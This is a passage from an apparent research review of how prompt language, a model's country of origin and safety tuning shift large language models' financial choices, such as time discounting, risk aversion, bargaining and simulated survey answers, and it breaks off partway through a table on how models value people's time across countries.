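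When GPT-4 explained its decisions, the two thresholds fell to about 2,290 and 2,390 tokens. None of the seven offers lies between them. Asking for an explanation changed the estimated discount rate more than twice as much as changing the language group did, and raised the share of choices for the later reward from 16% to 34.5%.

Both effects are small compared with the gap between GPT-4's discount rates and people's. When Goli and Singh asked GPT-4 in Danish about kroner, its discount rate was 1.287, so it would give up 1,000 kroner only for about 2,290 or more a year later. Two earlier studies of Danish people found rates of 0.28 and 0.252, so they would accept less than 1,300. GPT-4's choices would therefore be a poor guide to how patient Danish speakers are, even if it had learned that they are relatively patient.

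### Grammar, culture or training data?

A direct effect of grammar is unlikely, at least in English, because the test's options were worded as "receiving 1000 tokens in a month from now", with no verb in the future tense. If grammar did affect the choices, it must have done so through associations that GPT-4 learned in training. A better test would add or remove the future marker within one language, as Josie Chen and colleagues did.

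Cultural content could produce the same gap. Six of the ten weak-future languages come from northern Europe and the other four from East and Southeast Asia. If people in these regions write differently about saving, a model could learn the difference from that content rather than from grammar. Comparisons of human speakers have the same problem.

Goli and Singh translated GPT-4's explanations of its choices into English and sorted them by topic. In strong-future languages, risk came up about 21% less, relative to its average frequency, and opportunity cost about 14% more. They suggest that attitudes to risk may account for most of the difference in patience. But giving less weight to risk should make GPT-4 more patient, and it was less patient in these languages. Opportunity cost fits this result better, since tokens received early could earn something in the meantime. However, the topics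 in an explanation may not be what determined the choice.

Uneven training data might also matter, because a model makes more mistakes in languages that it was trained on less. In a separate check, GPT-3.5 picked the larger of two rewards due on the same date only 74% of the time. Random mistakes make a model that usually takes the early reward look more patient, because a random answer picks the later reward half the time. The estimates of GPT-4's discount rate allow for randomness, but the simple percentages do not.

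Those percentages varied widely between languages. GPT-4 chose the later reward 29% of the time in Malay and 4.9% in Russian. But the ranking of languages changed considerably between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and again when GPT-4 explained its choices. A lasting effect of grammar or culture should produce a more stable ranking, so these changes suggest that much of the variation is specific to a model and a prompt. The study's results cannot show which of the three explanations is right.

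### The price of an hour's wait

Language had much larger effects in *Cash or Comfort?*, which tested six models from 2024 and early 2025. The prompt told the model to make decisions for a user who had just arrived at an appointment and had no other commitments that day. The model had to accept or decline an offer to give the user some money back for waiting an hour.

The researchers tried each of 100 amounts between €0.10 and €1,000 five times and estimated the amount at which the model would accept half the time. The table shows these estimates in euros.

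| Model | English | French | Dutch | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 6.14 | 1.72 | over 1,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.82 | 3.95 | 2.59 | 4.26 |
| GPT-4o | 5.32 | 7.40 | 10.88 | 4.76 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.95 | 90.32 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.09 | 16.34 | 29.99 | 5.94 |

The researchers describe price changes of up to two orders of magnitude, but Llama's price in Chinese was over a thousand times its English price. GPT-4o's price in Chinese was only about 10% below its English price.

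The researchers doubt that the models use language to guess where the user lives and charge more for an hour in expensive countries. Prices were often much higher in French, Dutch and Chinese than in English, although the cost of living is not much higher where those languages are spoken. The Chinese results are especially hard to explain this way, because a model that associated Chinese with lower living costs would charge less in Chinese, and only GPT-4o and Claude did.

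Over €1,000 is an implausibly high price for anyone to put on an hour with nothing else to do, so Llama and Mixtral may have been rejecting the offer for some other reason. Even in English, most of the models sometimes turned down money for waiting zero minutes, and when the researchers asked why, a typical answer was that the offer seemed suspicious. The language of the question could change how often a model treats an offer as suspicious without changing how it values time.

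Small changes to the English prompt could also change a model's price, which makes some of the language effects less remarkable. Mixtral's price ranged from €0.55 when it reasoned before answering to €31.98 when the appointment was with a doctor. Llama's price stayed between €0.92 and €0.96 in every English version tested, so its refusal in Chinese is harder to attribute to ordinary variation between paraphrases. But the study used only one translation per language, so we can't tell how much of the change came from Chinese and how much from that particular wording.

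### Bargaining in Indian languages

In bargaining, changing the language could affect both the offers a model makes and those it accepts. In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had four models play 4,320 games against each other in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all released at least a year before the study. Every model played every other in both roles, 30 times for each game and language.

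The clearest differences came in an ultimatum game in which the models could negotiate over several turns.

| Language | Offers accepted | Average first offer |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93.1% | 43.3 |
| Hindi | 88.3% | 45.1 |
| Punjabi | 86.7% | 38.0 |
| Gujarati | 84.4% | 43.2 |

The drop in acceptance was statistically significant for Punjabi and Gujarati but not for Hindi. Less generous offers may explain the result in Punjabi. In Gujarati, the average first offer was almost the same as in English, so it seems that either the second player became more demanding or the later stages of the negotiation went worse. Negotiations took longer in all three Indian languages, but neither player's average payoff differed significantly from that in the English games.

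Language had less effect in a game between a buyer and a seller. Nearly all pairs reached a deal in every language, and prices did not differ significantly. In a third game, where the players exchanged two kinds of resources, language clearly affected how the models bargained but not how much they gained. They traded about 16 units on average in English and between 18 and 19 in each Indian language, but again ended up with similar payoffs.

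Sinha and colleagues repeated the ultimatum game with three other versions of the instruction, including one in the Indian languages. The main patterns remained. Acceptance was still lower in Gujarati and Punjabi, and first offers were still lowest in Punjabi. These patterns are therefore less likely to be an accident of wording than the results in *Cash or Comfort?*.

The comparison with English has a different weakness. In the main experiment, the researchers added an instruction for the Indian languages to speak and bargain only in that language and to "negotiate accordingly". The English games had no such instruction, and the rest of the prompt was in English for every group. A model could take "accordingly" as a request to imitate, for example, a Punjabi negotiator, which would make the prompt partly a role-play prompt.

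GPT-4o gave its reasons in the language of the negotiation, while the other models often gave theirs in English. Sinha and colleagues warn against treating any of the results as evidence about how speakers of these languages negotiate.

### Cooperation when the numbers change

Changing the language of a financial question often changes the numbers too, because a sum in Vietnamese dong has far more digits than the same sum in euros. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) studied both changes together in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*. They tested Grok 4.20, Qwen3 235B-A22B, GPT-5.4 Nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which are much newer than the models in the other language studies.

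Han and colleagues had two copies of the same model play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In every round, each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player received 10 and the other 0. Refusing to cooperate always lowers a player's own penalty in that round, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. The researchers multiplied all the penalties by each of ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. This makes no difference to a player who cares only about the penalties, just as a price is the same whether it is given in cents or dollars.

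The models' cooperation rates changed across the ten scales. Grok's ranged from 27% to 91%, and even Claude's, the steadiest, from 37% to 45%. Most of the larger shifts occurred when the penalties were very small, and the models did not all change in the same direction.

The researchers ran the games in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. Within each model, the effect of the scale was about twice as large in some languages as in others. Four of the five models were most sensitive to the scale in English. The most cooperative language differed from model to model, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models had learned a shared picture of each language's speakers.

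Differences in the prompts may explain part of this. The Chinese and Arabic versions described the outcomes as penalties but told the model to maximize its reward, while the other versions told it to minimize penalties. Han and colleagues therefore treat the five versions as different prompts rather than exact translations, and do not attribute the differences in results to culture.

Their results also matter for tests with real currencies. If a researcher translates a question from English into Vietnamese and converts dollars into dong, the answer might change because of the language or because of the larger numbers. Goli and Singh avoided this problem by using tokens, but people asking for advice normally use their local currency.

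### Gains and losses in four languages

Mental accounting is people's habit of sorting money into separate mental budgets and judging gains and losses within each, rather than against their total wealth. Someone might spend a tax refund on a holiday but refuse to use savings for it, although the money is equally useful. Leng, in *Can LLMs Mimic Human-Like Mental Accounting and Behavioral Biases?* (2024), tested LLMs for this habit in English, Chinese, Spanish and French.

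The models showed loss aversion in Spanish and French but not in English or Chinese. Loss aversion means that a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size. Leng also looked at gains and losses spread over time. People usually keep gains separate, to enjoy each one, but combine their losses. In every language except English, the models tended to keep both separate.

Loss aversion is a common human tendency, so its presence in French and Spanish but not in English or Chinese does not match any known difference between people. The pattern also does not fit the linguistic-savings hypothesis, which groups English with French and Spanish, and Chinese separately. These results are from 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

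### Do the changes match differences between speakers?

If models had learned the financial preferences of each language's speakers, changing the language should shift different models' choices in the same direction, and that direction should match surveys of people. The closest result to this is that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more patient in weak-future languages, but the difference was small, and researchers still dispute the human pattern it resembles.

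Where models do agree, their answers in English often differ from those in every other language tested. All six models in *Cash or Comfort?* required more money in both French and Dutch than in English, and trade increased in all three Indian languages. No obvious cultural trait would explain either result. A simpler possible explanation is that developers train and test their models most heavily in English, which makes behavior in other languages less predictable, but none of these studies tested it.

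Even a consistent effect of language would be only a rough guide to what users want. Song and colleagues found that average risk aversion differed widely between the people they studied in Nanjing and those in Hong Kong, though both cities are Chinese-speaking. On present evidence, changing the language can alter a model's financial choice, sometimes drastically, but the changes look more erratic than cultural.

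## Do models built in different countries make different financial choices?

Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba probably train their models on more Chinese text than American developers do, and Chinese rules from 2023 require models to reflect socialist values. So it is reasonable to expect each country's models to make financial choices similar to those of its savers.

There are also reasons to expect little difference. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Made-in China, Thinking in America* that about half of the text on the internet is in English and that standard training methods may spread American values. OpenAI has also alleged that DeepSeek trained its models on output from OpenAI's models, which could have passed on some of the same tendencies.

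### Lotteries and delays

*Artificial Finance* compared seven models' median answers to 14 questions from an international survey with those of people in 53 countries. The models were DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and five GPT models. Newer models have since replaced them all.

Eight questions asked for the highest price the model would pay to play a lottery or to avoid a possible loss. The prompt asked for the model's own preference and added that no calculation was needed. Yet the median answer was exactly the expected value in 52 of the 56 combinations of model and question, so the answers look like calculations.

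People answered very differently from the models. The models would pay $5,750 to $6,000 for a 60% chance of $10,000, while the median across all the countries and models was $100. Another question asked for the smallest acceptable prize in a gamble with an even chance of winning it or losing $25. Most of the models answered about $25, while the overall median was $50. On five of the 14 questions, all seven models had the same median, so DeepSeek matched the American models.

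For the questions about delay, respondents gave the amounts in one year and in ten years that would be as attractive as $100 now. The models' median answers were $105 and $259, compared with $200 and $1,000 across all the countries and models. These models were therefore much more patient than most people, whereas GPT-4 in 2023 was much less patient.

To check whether the answers were consistent, the researchers used a formula that gives an amount x, received after t years, a present value of

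β × f^t × x

f is the share of a reward's value that remains after each year of delay, and β is a one-time reduction factor for any delayed reward. Neither should be above 1. If X is the one-year answer and Y the ten-year answer, then f = (X/Y)^(1/9) and β = 100/(fX).

The researchers found a β of 1.13 for Gemini. A β above 1 would mean that money becomes more attractive merely by not being immediate, but the models were probably applying interest rates inconsistently. For example, $100 grows to $105 in one year at 5% interest, but it takes 10% a year to reach $259 in ten years. Answers of $105 and $259 would therefore give an f of 0.90 and a β of 1.05.

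They also report that f was above 1 for DeepSeek and three GPT models, which is hard to reconcile with their own table. An f above 1 would require a model's answer for a ten-year wait to be lower than its answer for a one-year wait, but the lowest ten-year median was $150 and the highest one-year median was $110. Whatever the errors were, DeepSeek did not stand out from the American models.

### The match with Tanzania

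The researchers also grouped the models and countries by how closely their 14 answers were correlated. By this measure, two sets of answers are close if they have the same pattern of highs and lows, even if the amounts in one set are larger. DeepSeek, Gemini and the GPT models formed one group, and Tanzania was the only country in it.

The researchers suggest that this may reflect the East African workers who helped train the models by rating their output. *TIME* magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had used Kenyan workers to label toxic text, but that work is unlikely to teach a model how to price a lottery, and the report does not concern DeepSeek. The researchers acknowledge they cannot establish a cause without access to the training data.

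The match is weak evidence that the models inherited anything from Tanzania. Some country will always be the nearest, even if it is not very similar. The lottery questions also strongly influenced the result, since they made up eight of the 14 questions and accounted for most of the main difference between profiles. Tanzania may have matched only because participants there named high prices. They may have liked risk or understood the questions differently, while the models probably just multiplied the prize by its probability.

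In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) used a survey of cultural values to compare eight models with people in six countries. They found that GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 were closest to Iran. This match is equally unexpected, because neither model comes from Iran and their developers had no obvious reason to favor Iranian views.

### Risk aversion across developers

Buchanan and Foster's comparison is more precise and covers twelve models available in June 2026. Each model chose between two portfolios described by their average return and standard deviation, a measure of how widely returns vary.

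Before writing each word, a language model gives every possible next word a score. For the seven open models, Buchanan and Foster could read these scores, and they used the gap between the scores for "A" and "B" to measure how strongly each model favored one portfolio. They recorded the gap with the portfolios in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first option. For the five closed models, they asked the same questions repeatedly and estimated preferences from how often each model chose each portfolio.

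They assumed that a portfolio with average return m and standard deviation s, both in percent, has the value

m − a(s² + m²)

where a higher a means more risk aversion.

| Developer | Country | Models and estimates of a |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3 8B 0.003, Qwen3 14B 0.003 |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude 4.5 Haiku 0.004, Claude 4.6 Sonnet 0.005 |
| Google | United States | Gemma 4 31B 0.004, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite 0.004, Gemma 2 9B 0.008 |
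| OpenAI | United States | GPT-4o mini 0.004, GPT-4o 0.007 |
| Meta | United States | Llama 3.1 70B 0.005, Llama 3.1 8B 0.009 |
| Mistral | France | Ministral 3 8B 0.011 |

Suppose one portfolio returns 5% on average with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 8% with a standard deviation of 25%. Under the formula, a model would choose the second if its value of a is below about 0.0053. Both Qwen models and GPT-4o mini would choose it, but GPT-4o would choose the safer one.

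The two Qwen models were the least risk averse, but this is weak evidence that Chinese models in general are less risk averse. Both come from the same company, and the gap between their estimates and those of several American models is smaller than the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

The models passed most of the consistency tests. They always preferred a portfolio with a higher return and less risk, and they rarely preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. But besides their bias towards one position, they failed a test that added a third portfolio worse than both of the others. The addition should not affect the choice between the original two, but it changed how strongly the models preferred one over the other. Gemma 4 did worst, with an average score equivalent to a fifteenfold change in the odds. Such shifts matter mostly when a model is nearly indifferent between two portfolios, which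 is also when a small national difference would show up.

A model's risk aversion can also depend on the task. Both studies tested GPT-4o. In *Artificial Finance*, it priced at least four of the eight lotteries at exactly their expected value, as a risk-neutral player would. When Buchanan and Foster asked it to choose a portfolio by answering with a single letter, it was among the more risk-averse models.

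*AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) tested a larger sample of 50 models, accessed around January 2025. In one task, each model gave a score from 0 to 10 for how much of $100 it would put into a stock-market fund rather than Treasury bonds. The researchers did not compare countries, but they published every model's score. The 12 Chinese models averaged 6.0 and the 26 from large American developers averaged 5.8, and the two groups' ranges overlap almost completely.

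Models from the same developer sometimes differed far more than that. Google's Gemma 2 27B averaged 2.4, while the smaller Gemma 2 9B averaged 7.0. The larger version of the Chinese model Baichuan2 described itself as risk-loving every time, and the smaller version described itself as risk-averse every time, but their investment scores were much closer, at 6.9 and 5.9.

### How safety tuning affects risk taking

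Differences in later tuning could explain some of this variation. Developers usually tune their models to be harmless, helpful and honest, for example by training them to refuse to give bomb-making instructions. To test whether such tuning also changes financial choices, Ouyang and colleagues tuned five models on 178 examples, each with a good and a bad response to a user.

The effect was largest for Mistral 7B, which had received the least safety tuning beforehand. The table gives its average answers before and after tuning. In the bet, the model had $10 and could stake any part of it, with a 33% chance of winning 2.5 times the stake.

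| Version of Mistral | Willingness to take risks (0–10) | Amount bet out of $10 | Stock fund score (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.28 | 5.65 | 5.84 |
| Tuned for harmlessness | 6.27 | 3.62 | 5.40 |
| Tuned for helpfulness | 7.02 | 4.71 | 6.92 |
| Tuned for honesty | 6.03 | 3.77 | 6.26 |
| Tuned for all three | 4.05 | 1.05 | 3.49 |

Tuning for all three qualities made Mistral more cautious in every task. The three versions tuned for a single quality all bet less than the original, but those tuned for helpfulness or honesty put more into the stock fund.

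The caution was also hard to reverse. When told to be risk-loving, the version tuned for all three still bet nothing and gave the stock fund only 3.92. The original model, given the same instruction, bet $8.76 and gave the fund 7.23.

Across the five models, a 10% rise in the score on ethical questions reduced risk taking by 2% to 8%. The size of the effect is uncertain, because five models are a small sample and Mistral's ethics score rose the most. GPT-4o already answered over 90% of the ethical questions correctly, and its choices changed little. Tuning also made Mistral's language much less positive, so a general shift towards pessimism may partly explain its caution.

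Ouyang and colleagues report similar overall patterns for all five models, including Alibaba's Qwen. Safety tuning alone could therefore make a Chinese and an American model differ in risk aversion.

### Missing news about Chinese companies

Models can also disagree about an investment because they have different information. In *When LLMs Go Abroad*, Cao, Wang and Yi (2026) tested ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) and DeepSeek R1 on 4,978 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. Each model received a company's name and stock ticker, predicted its share price and earnings per share for the end of 2024, and wrote a short description of the business. The models' training data ended around mid-2024, so neither could have learned the outcomes.

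ChatGPT's price forecasts were on average 2.42 yuan higher than DeepSeek's, a gap equal to 12.5% of the average actual price. Its earnings forecasts were 0.40 yuan per share higher, or 68% of average actual earnings. It also described the companies more positively. This optimism made ChatGPT less accurate than DeepSeek, with errors 12% larger for prices and 68% larger for earnings.

Cao and colleagues call this "foreign bias" because human investors usually favor companies from their own country. If models inherited that habit, DeepSeek should have been the more optimistic of the two.

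The researchers suspected that ChatGPT had seen too little Chinese news. In the two years before the training data ended, the average company appeared in about 27 articles in their database of Chinese media and fewer than two in their American one. The Chinese coverage was also more negative overall. A model that relied mainly on American sources would therefore miss a lot of bad news.

If this explanation is right, ChatGPT should be too pessimistic about a company when the news it missed was good, and the results fit. ChatGPT's price forecast was about 3 yuan higher than DeepSeek's for companies whose negative news appeared almost only in Chinese media, and about 0.7 yuan lower for companies whose positive news appeared almost only in Chinese media. The gap was also about 30% smaller for companies that were also listed in the United States, which receive more coverage in English.

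In the most direct test, Cao and colleagues gave ChatGPT and DeepSeek summaries of the Chinese news about each company. ChatGPT's price forecasts fell by about 3.2 yuan, while DeepSeek's hardly changed. The table compares this result with the results of other changes to the test.

| Version of the test | ChatGPT's price forecast minus DeepSeek's, in yuan |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.42 |
| Chinese news supplied | −0.80 (not significant) |
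| Web search allowed | 0.53 |
| Prompt in Chinese | 1.52 |
| GPT-5 nano in place of GPT-4.1 | 1.66 |
| Forecast for twelve months ahead | 1.85 |

Giving the models the Chinese news also eliminated the gaps in their earnings forecasts and in the tone of their descriptions. Prompting in Chinese was less effective, reducing the price gap by only about a third.

Two further tests count against a general difference in optimism. The models' forecasts did not differ significantly for 5,844 American companies or for 100 invented companies with Chinese-sounding names. The second test suggests that a Chinese-sounding name alone does not make ChatGPT optimistic, although a sample of 100 could miss a small effect.

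Cao and colleagues conclude that the Chinese news was probably missing from ChatGPT's training data, rather than present but poorly learned. The experiment cannot fully separate the two, since news in the prompt could also make up for poor learning. In either case, the gap came from a difference in information, because if ChatGPT had simply valued Chinese companies more highly, it should have remained more optimistic than DeepSeek after reading the same news.

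The experiment did not ask the models to invest, so it cannot show whether they differ in patience or risk aversion. But it shows how a study could mistake a difference in information for a difference in values. If ChatGPT recommended more Chinese shares than DeepSeek, it might look more willing to take risks when it had only missed some bad news. Lottery questions avoid this problem because they state all the payoffs.

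This bias may also affect people who use the models. After ChatGPT's release, analysts based in the United States became slightly more optimistic about Chinese companies relative to analysts based in China. The shift followed the same gaps in news coverage, but the researchers could not tell which analysts had used ChatGPT.

### General values in Chinese and American models

Chinese and American models might express different values even if their financial choices are similar. Haslett and colleagues gave two surveys to ten models from each country. One covered moral concerns such as care, loyalty and authority, and the other asked whether actions such as divorce or claiming government benefits without being entitled to them can be justified. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of thousands of Chinese and American people.

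All 20 models answered more like the Americans. On the moral survey, the country where a model was built made no significant difference. On the other survey, Chinese models leaned less towards American answers, but the difference was only a tenth as large as the overall lean. Prompting the models in Chinese or telling them they were Chinese also reduced the lean only a little.

Most of the difference on the moral survey came from questions about care, which American participants and the models both rated highly. Haslett and colleagues suggest that tuning for harmlessness may be responsible. If so, the same kind of tuning could make models from both countries more cautious with money and closer to American moral views.

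The moral survey is an imperfect measure of national differences, because the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese participants' answers.

Luther and Brown also found that two DeepSeek models gave survey answers closest to those of the United States and furthest from those of China. DeepSeek-V3.1 was closer to the American results than GPT-5 was. One of the main questions in the survey's measure of "long-term orientation" was about national pride, so a model's score on that measure is weak evidence of whether it would wait a year for a larger payment.

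Other researchers have found the national differences one might expect. Haslett and colleagues describe a 2024 comparison by Xuelin Liu and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 and Gemini expressed individualist values, while the Chinese models ChatGLM-2 and Ernie expressed collectivist ones. The comparison's only human baseline was a group of 30 Chinese university students.

In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of a model's origin from that of the prompt's language. They gave eight psychological tasks, none of them financial, to American and Chinese models in both English and Chinese, and collected 100 answers for each combination of origin and language. GPT-4o and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 did the text tasks, and an image model from each company did the drawing.

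The American and Chinese models differed in many ways, but these differences were often the reverse of those between people. In one task, the model had to choose the two most closely related items from sets such as a seagull, the sky and a dog. East Asian participants tend to pair the seagull with the sky, where it lives, while Americans tend to pair it with the dog, since both are animals. GPT-4o chose the typically East Asian pairing more often than ERNIE did, and ERNIE chose it less often in Chinese than in English.

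Some results matched human patterns. When asked to depict success, the American image model drew more scenes of excitement and the Chinese one drew more scenes of calm. In another task, the models rated possible reasons why an employee was always late. ERNIE gave more weight than GPT-4o to causes involving the group, as one would expect of a Chinese participant, but also slightly more to the employee's own character. Hu and colleagues suggest that tuning a model to be a positive, helpful assistant can hide cultural tendencies. When asked in English how often it would ideally feel calm, pleasant emotions, ERNIE gave the maximum rating all 100 times.

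These studies disagree partly because they measured different things, but the number of models also matters. Hu and colleagues tested only one text model from each country, so they could not tell a national trait from a peculiarity of GPT-4o or ERNIE. A single pair can mislead, as the investment scores collected by Ouyang and colleagues show. Chinese models appear to take more risks than American ones if Baichuan2 13B (6.9) is compared with Gemma 2 27B (2.4), but fewer if Qwen2.5 0.5B (4.1) is compared with GPT-3.5 Turbo (7.2).

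## Can models reproduce the financial choices of people from a given country?

A role-play prompt might ask a model to answer as a 40-year-old woman in Nanjing with a degree and a modest income. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) argues that economists can use models this way because the way developers train and design them makes them "implicit computational models of humans". A researcher can give a simulated person some money and information and see what that person does.

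Such simulations are much cheaper than surveys. In *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, He, Goethals and colleagues (2026) put about 47,000 questions covering 193 countries to each of five models, for $2 to $28 per model. Role-play also tests what a model has learned. A model that can predict how people in Dhaka respond to a gamble has usable knowledge about them, even if its own choices are very different from theirs. However, as *Beyond WEIRD* points out, most early tests did not check whether simulated respondents reflect the views of people outside Western, industrialized countries.

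A simulation can match a country's average, the ranking of countries or the spread within a country without matching the other two. Suppose average risk aversion is 0.3 in one country and 0.6 in another. A model whose simulated respondents average 0.9 and 1.2 gets the ranking right but both averages wrong. If every simulated person in the first country had a risk aversion of exactly 0.3, the average would be right but the spread would be wrong, because real people differ in how much risk they accept.

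### Lottery choices in four cities

Song and colleagues used GPT-4o and o1-mini, which newer models have since replaced, to simulate every respondent in their four lottery surveys: 997 people in Hong Kong, 145 in Nanjing, 101 in Dhaka and 64 in Sydney. They then estimated risk aversion, r, from the real answers and from the models' answers.

| City | People | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanjing | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
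| Dhaka | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Sydney | 0.42 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| Hong Kong | 0.77 | 1.62 | 0.51 |

GPT-4o was too cautious in every city. For a respondent with the real respondents' average r, the Sydney gamble described earlier, an even chance of 20 or 0.5, is worth about 7.3. That respondent would choose the sure 8 over the gamble, but would gamble in the two other questions, where the sure amounts are 6 and 4. At GPT-4o's average r, the gamble is worth only 1.7, so the simulated respondent would never take it. At o1-mini's average, it is worth 5.6, so the simulated respondent would take it only over the sure 4.

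Song and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o and o1-mini are generally more cautious than people. This was true of o1-mini in three cities, but in Hong Kong it was less cautious than the real respondents. As a result, it ranked Hong Kong as the second least cautious of the four cities, although the real respondents there were the most cautious. GPT-4o's averages were less accurate, but it ranked all four cities in the right order.

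GPT-4o's ranking may reflect the different lotteries used in the surveys more than knowledge of the cities. Respondents in Nanjing and Dhaka made ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, as the chance of the higher prize rose from 10% to 100%. In Nanjing, the safer lottery paid 2 or 1.60 and the riskier one paid 3.85 or 0.10. In Dhaka, the safer lottery paid 8 or 6 and the riskier one paid 20 or 1. Under the formula, a player who takes the riskier lottery whenever the chance of the higher prize is at least 60% has an r between about 0.15 and 0.41 in Nanjing, and between about 0.58 and 0.84 in Dhaka. Both models' estimates fall within these ranges, so the models could have followed this same rule in both cities without knowing how the residents differ.

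Sydney and Hong Kong are a fairer comparison because their lotteries were identical except that all the amounts were 100 times larger in Hong Kong, which should make no difference under the formula. GPT-4o correctly made the Hong Kong respondents more cautious than the Sydney ones, while o1-mini made them less cautious. But GPT-4o's result might come from the larger numbers rather than the country, since Han and colleagues found that changing the scale of the payoffs can change a model's choices.

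For the two Chinese-speaking cities, Song and colleagues also gave the prompts in Chinese. All four estimates moved further from those of the real respondents. GPT-4o's estimate for Nanjing changed the most, rising from 0.36 to 0.95, compared with 0.13 for people. Song and colleagues suggest that the models learned mostly from English text and miss cultural cues in Chinese. The wording may also matter, because the Chinese prompt was a translation of the English one. Their published sample uses simplified characters, while people in Hong Kong normally write traditional ones.

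The study provides less evidence about spread. The simulated respondents formed a similar bell-shaped distribution in every city, while the distributions of real people varied in shape and sometimes nearly had two peaks. But Song and colleagues calculated r from a person's age, gender, education and income, so two people with the same profile received the same r even if they had made different choices. The comparison therefore leaves out much of the variety among real people.

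### Games in small-scale societies

*LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja, 2025) tested whether GPT-3.5 could stand in for people economists find hard to reach. It covered the Hadza of Tanzania, the Orma of Kenya, and four South American societies: the Machiguenga, Tsimané, Aché and Yanomami.

For each society, the researchers' software searched the web for characteristics of its people and picked out the most relevant passages, often from Wikipedia and *National Geographic*. A language model then turned the passages into a profile of the society's economy, family structure and values. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 this profile and instructed it to answer as a representative member of the society. They call the result a "synthetic cultural agent".

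The agents played the dictator and ultimatum games with $10, which the prompt described as a day's wage. They answered yes or no 100 times to each split from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten percentage points. The table compares their ultimatum game answers with field data, which exist for every society except the Yanomami. Low offers are 10% to 30%.

| Society | People's most common offer | Offer the agent agreed to most often | Share of offers people refused | Share of low offers the agent refused |
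|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadza | 30% | 60% | 24% | 77% |
| Machiguenga | 15% | 60% | 5% | 54% |
| Orma | 30% | 60% | 4% | 72% |
| Tsimané | 25% | 60% or 70% | 0% | 68% |
| Aché | 50% | 60% | 0% | 73% |

The two columns on refusals cover different ranges of offers, but the agents clearly refused far more often than the people they were imitating. No Aché player in the field turned down an offer, while the Aché agent refused 39% of equal splits. The profiles probably did make GPT-3.5 more accepting, since without one it refused almost every offer of half or less.

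González Bonorino and colleagues acknowledge these gaps in the averages but argue that the agents still resemble the real societies qualitatively. The evidence for this is weak. The Hadza refused the most offers in the field, and among these five societies the Hadza agent refused the most low offers. However, the researchers describe its lead over the Tsimané agent as significant, when it is not significant in their table. The Aché agent came second, although no real Aché player refused an offer. The Machiguenga made the lowest offers in the field, but their agent was the most willing to offer 60%.

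In the dictator game, the six agents accepted fewer than 3% of the proposed splits. Real Orma and Tsimané people most often give half, but the agents representing them accepted an equal split only four and three times out of 100, respectively. The researchers conclude that none of the agents was purely selfish, since all of them usually declined to give nothing. But the agents also declined nearly every other split, so these refusals are weak evidence of a preference for sharing. The prompt did not explain what would happen after a "no", so an agent may have treated refusal as a way to avoid the decision.

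The agents may also have taken their profiles too literally. In one ultimatum game, the Hadza agent refused an offer of 60% of the money because receiving more than the other player would conflict with Hadza equality. The real Hadza share food widely, but in the dictator game they most often gave between nothing and 10%. An accurate description of a society's values can therefore still lead to a wrong prediction about how its members play a game with an anonymous partner.

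The study did not test whether GPT-3.5 reproduces the variation among people within a society. Each society had one representative agent, and repeating a question 100 times measures the randomness of the model's answers rather than differences between people. A statistically significant difference between two agents shows only that their profiles affected the answers differently.

### Had the model already read the results?

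Most of the field studies appeared between 2000 and 2008, and economists discuss them often, so GPT-3.5 may have learned their results in training. In *LLMs Can Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, a later version of the paper, González Bonorino and colleagues concede that their test does not meet a standard proposed by other economists, which requires that a model be checked against results that are not in its training data. They add that repeating known results could still be useful if it makes an agent more representative.

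That defense works only for well-studied societies, where a researcher could read the original paper instead. A simulation would be most valuable for an unstudied society. A better test, which the researchers propose as the next step, is to record the agent's answers before anyone runs the experiment. Their Yanomami agent already provides a prediction to check. It made few offers of any size and refused 91% of low offers.

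These agents had little success in reproducing people's choices, though, so there is little for memorization to explain. If GPT-3.5 had repeated the published results, the Orma agent would have accepted equal splits in the dictator game. Memorized answers are also unlikely to have affected the four-city lottery study much, because the individual survey responses are not public.

### What an hour is worth in 193 countries

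He and colleagues used the task from *Cash or Comfort?*, in which a model decides whether a user who has arrived at an appointment should wait an hour in return for money. They changed only the country the user is in. The model decides for the user rather than role-playing as them, so the task measures the value the model assigns to the time of people in each country.

In 2026, the researchers tested five models on all 193 members of the United Nations. For each country, they tried 49 amounts between $1 and $25 and estimated the amount at which the model would start to accept. They repeated the experiment with two paraphrases of the prompt.

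They then compared these prices with each country's average income and with a patience score from a survey of people. R² is the share of the variation in prices between countries that a straight-line relationship with income or patience can account for. The prices and R² values below are averages over the three versions of the prompt, except for Mistral's R² values, which come from two.

| Model | Africa | Europe | R² with income | R² with patience |
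|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $13.10 | $20.70 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $2.30 | $6.60 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.10 | $6.30 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
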